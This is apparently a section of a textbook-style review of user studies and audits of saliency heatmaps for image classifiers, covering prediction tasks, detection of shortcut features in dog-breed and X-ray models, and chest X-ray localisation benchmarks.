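In a user study, researchers compare people who see relevance scores with people who don't, on a task such as predicting a network's next answer. If the first group does better, the scores are useful for that task. Usefulness, faithfulness and plausibility are different properties, and plausibility is how well a heatmap matches what a person expects to see. A heatmap that marks the dog in a photograph of a dog is plausible, but it is faithful only if the network relied on the dog, and useful only if it helps someone do something better than they could without it.

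### Predicting a network's answers

For *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people through an online marketplace for small tasks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images and the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some participants also saw heatmaps for the five study images, but a baseline group did not. Nobody saw heatmaps for the new images, because a heatmap could give away the answer. Another control group saw heatmaps computed from the image alone, without the network, in case any heatmap makes people pay more attention.

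The experiment used three pairs of classes:

- Huskies and wolves, which the network told apart by the background, such as snow or grass.
- Leaves from two plant families that laypeople cannot distinguish by shape.
- Red foxes and kit foxes, which the network often confused.

For the animals, half of the network's answers were wrong, so participants who simply named the right animal would be correct only half the time. After excluding uncooperative participants, Colin and colleagues had about 30 people per group for each pair. These are the percentages of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds:

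| Shown while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Heatmap from the image alone | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient norm | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Grad-CAM produces a coarse heatmap from the activations and gradients of the last convolutional layer. The gradient norm, which ranks pixels in the same order as sensitivity analysis, was significantly better than no heatmap only for the leaves. Gradient times input was not significantly better for any pair. The paper's formula multiplies each pixel by the size of the gradient, ignoring its sign, so this result may not carry over to the usual signed version.

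Colin and colleagues suspect that the size of the relevant features explains why the gradient helped with leaves but not with wolves. The leaf network seemed to rely on veins and edges, which a pixel-by-pixel heatmap can show well. A snowy background is one large feature, but a noisy gradient breaks it into many small specks, which viewers may not recognise as one thing. SmoothGrad reduces this noise and helped significantly with both pairs. People who saw the gradient also seemed to need practice with the wolves. Their accuracy rose from 54 per cent in the first round to 73 per cent in the third, while the baseline group's rose from 56 to 63 per cent, though each figure comes from only about 210 answers.

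No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues propose that this is because a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the network but not which features it used there. If a heatmap marks the ears of both species, viewers still don't know which ear shape the network associates with a red fox. In support, they found that methods were less useful when the highlighted patches of the two classes looked alike, and they suggest that heatmaps may stop helping above a certain level of similarity. In their own data, however, integrated gradients significantly helped people with the leaves, even though its highlighted leaf patches were more alike (0.411) than the fox patches were for most methods (0.378 to 0.410).

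### Deciding whether a model is ready for sale

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, used a task closer to a real decision than predicting answers. They asked 54 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the model's predicted breeds and heatmaps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They then rated how likely they would be to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

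One model worked normally. The others had a randomised top layer, had learned from random labels, had to classify breeds missing from the training data, or relied on the background. This last model was trained on images in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees.

With gradient heatmaps, participants gave the normal model an average rating of 3.88 and the background model 2.35. They rejected the other faulty models more firmly, but mostly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. The background model's predictions were probably right, since the test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training data. Most participants said the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they had expected. The gradient heatmaps therefore probably helped, although some people still recommended the background model.

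The study cannot show how much the heatmaps helped, because no group judged the models without them. The photographs could also have made participants suspicious, because they always showed a given breed against the same odd background. Adebayo and colleagues note that people may rely less on predicted labels in fields that are less familiar to them than dog breeds.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

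In a follow-up study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added the missing control group. They asked 200 people to rate dog-breed models on the same kind of scale, and warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions. The user study did not include the plain gradient or gradient times input, so SmoothGrad is the nearest substitute.

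Participants who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps gave the model that relied on a shortcut a median rating of 3, with or without the warning, while those who saw only predictions gave it 4 in both cases. SmoothGrad may have made people more cautious, but it did not lead them to reject the model. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, had received the warning and seen TCAV scores. TCAV measures how strongly the output depends on a concept the user has chosen, so a user must already suspect the shortcut to choose the right concept.

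The 2022 study also examined plain gradients in experiments without users. Adebayo and colleagues added a small tag to the images of one class, such as the letters "MGH" on hand X-rays of children before puberty. They trained some models on the tagged images and others on untagged ones. To confirm what the models had learned, they added the tag to images that a model had assigned to other classes. The models trained on tagged images then switched to the tagged class more than 85 per cent of the time, and the other models did so less than 10 per cent of the time.

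They then compared gradient heatmaps of tagged images with a mask that marked only the tag. A structural similarity (SSIM) of 1 would be a perfect match:

| Model | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Does not rely on the tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

The heatmaps matched the mask moderately well when the model used the tag, but almost as well when it didn't. For the dogs, the match was better for the models that ignored the tag than for those that used it. A bright tag in a gradient heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it. Adding the tag to other images and checking whether the predicted class changes is a much better test. When the shortcut was a blurred background instead of a tag, the similarity for the faulty models was only 0.13 to 0.29.

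Unsuspected shortcuts are also hard to detect because the user may never look at an image that contains one. Even a faithful heatmap of an untagged X-ray cannot highlight the tag. Heatmaps of ordinary images could then reveal the fault only if they looked strange. The gradient heatmaps of faulty and normal models did differ on untagged images, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. But an engineer usually has no normal model for comparison, and two sound models can also produce quite different gradients.

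*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which is more optimistic about other explanations, proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown shortcuts. Its subtitle states that some explanations "may be effective".

### Audits on chest X-rays

Medical researchers often use heatmaps to show that a network has found the diseased area. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) audited eight methods, including the plain gradient but not gradient times input. The audit had no participants and used two public collections of chest X-rays in which experts had marked the affected areas, one for pneumonia and one for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall).

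Arun and colleagues trained networks to detect each disease and checked whether pixels inside the marked area received higher scores than pixels outside it. One comparison was with a network trained specifically to locate the disease. Another was with the average of all the expert markings in the training and validation data, used as the same "heatmap" for every patient. In the table, 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation:

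| Heatmap | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Average marking | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Gradient heatmaps located both diseases less accurately than the average marking did. For pneumothorax, the difference was statistically significant on the study's main measure, which accounts better for the small size of the marked areas. The heatmaps still reflected some of what the networks had learned, since they located both diseases better than gradient heatmaps from networks with random weights.

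Arun and colleagues also scrambled the weights, as in the randomisation tests described earlier. A method passed if its heatmap then differed from the original at least as much as the heatmaps of two randomly chosen X-rays differed from each other. The gradient passed on pneumonia, with a similarity of 0.173 against a limit of 0.200. It narrowly failed on pneumothorax, with 0.250 against 0.239, so this failure is only weak evidence against the method.

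The results on repeatability were clearer. When Arun and colleagues trained the same type of network twice, the two sets of gradient heatmaps had a similarity below 0.5 for both diseases. Between two different types of network, the similarity on pneumothorax was only 0.169, the lowest of all eight methods. The networks that located pneumothorax directly reached a similarity of 0.976 when trained twice.

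A doctor will find heatmaps hard to use if they change every time the network is retrained, but each heatmap may still be faithful to its own network. Two equally accurate networks can respond differently to small changes in the same X-ray, and Arun and colleagues acknowledge that nothing requires the networks' explanations to agree. The high agreement between the locating networks is unsurprising because they had learned to reproduce the same expert markings.

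*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), an audit by Saporta and colleagues, compared seven methods with a human benchmark. It covered ten conditions, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Grad-CAM, which it examined in more detail, fell furthest short of that benchmark when the abnormality was small or had a complex shape. These findings do not apply directly to pixel gradients, because Grad-CAM's heatmaps are much coarser.

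### Agreement with a radiologist

The average marking shows most clearly why overlap with an expert's marking does not measure faithfulness. It contains no information about the network and does not depend on the patient, so it cannot explain any decision. It still overlaps well with experts' markings because diseases tend to appear in similar parts of the chest.

A faithful heatmap can also score poorly. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a tube into the chest, so a network can learn to recognise the tube instead of the disease. Arun and colleagues point out that a heatmap that correctly highlights the tube would then overlap little with the radiologist's marking. A heatmap that highlighted the diseased area would match the marking but hide the network's mistake.

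The review *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns that heatmaps may highlight regions that correlate with the labels but are not valid evidence of disease. For a hospital that only wants to locate disease, Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained to do that.

### Why users and automatic tests can disagree

Colin and colleagues compared each method's usefulness with its result in a deletion test. Methods that did well in the test were not more useful, and some of those with the best results were among the least useful for the wolves and leaves. Two other automatic measures of faithfulness predicted usefulness no better. The evidence is limited, with only six methods and three pairs of classes, but it shows that developers can't assume a better deletion result will help users.

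People may be unable to interpret a score even when it is faithful to the model. Adebayo and colleagues mention an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which participants struggled to find the mistakes of a linear model that predicted house prices, even when they could see its coefficients. A linear model's coefficients are its exact gradient, so errors in the explanation cannot account for the difficulty. An image heatmap is even harder to interpret because it has thousands of scores.

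The tasks also differ. A deletion test deals with one image at a time, whereas participants in Colin and colleagues' study had to work out a general rule from 15 images and apply it to new ones. Scores can be correct for each image without revealing the rule. None of the three user studies asked participants to change an input slightly, which is the task that suits sensitivity analysis best. The biologists who used squared derivatives to adjust their yeast simulation did have such a task, but their project had no control group working without the scores.

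Readable heatmaps carry the opposite risk, which is that people may trust them because they look right. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly, although the method had failed the randomisation test by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues on ordinary photographs. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, the researchers preferred the focused heatmaps of Grad-CAM and similar methods. They also ran an automatic test on chest X-rays, which kept only the highest-ranked parts of each image and measured the prediction. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, below the 0.683 of a random mask. The researchers concluded that people should use the test with caution, but the heatmaps they preferred may also have missed what the network needed.
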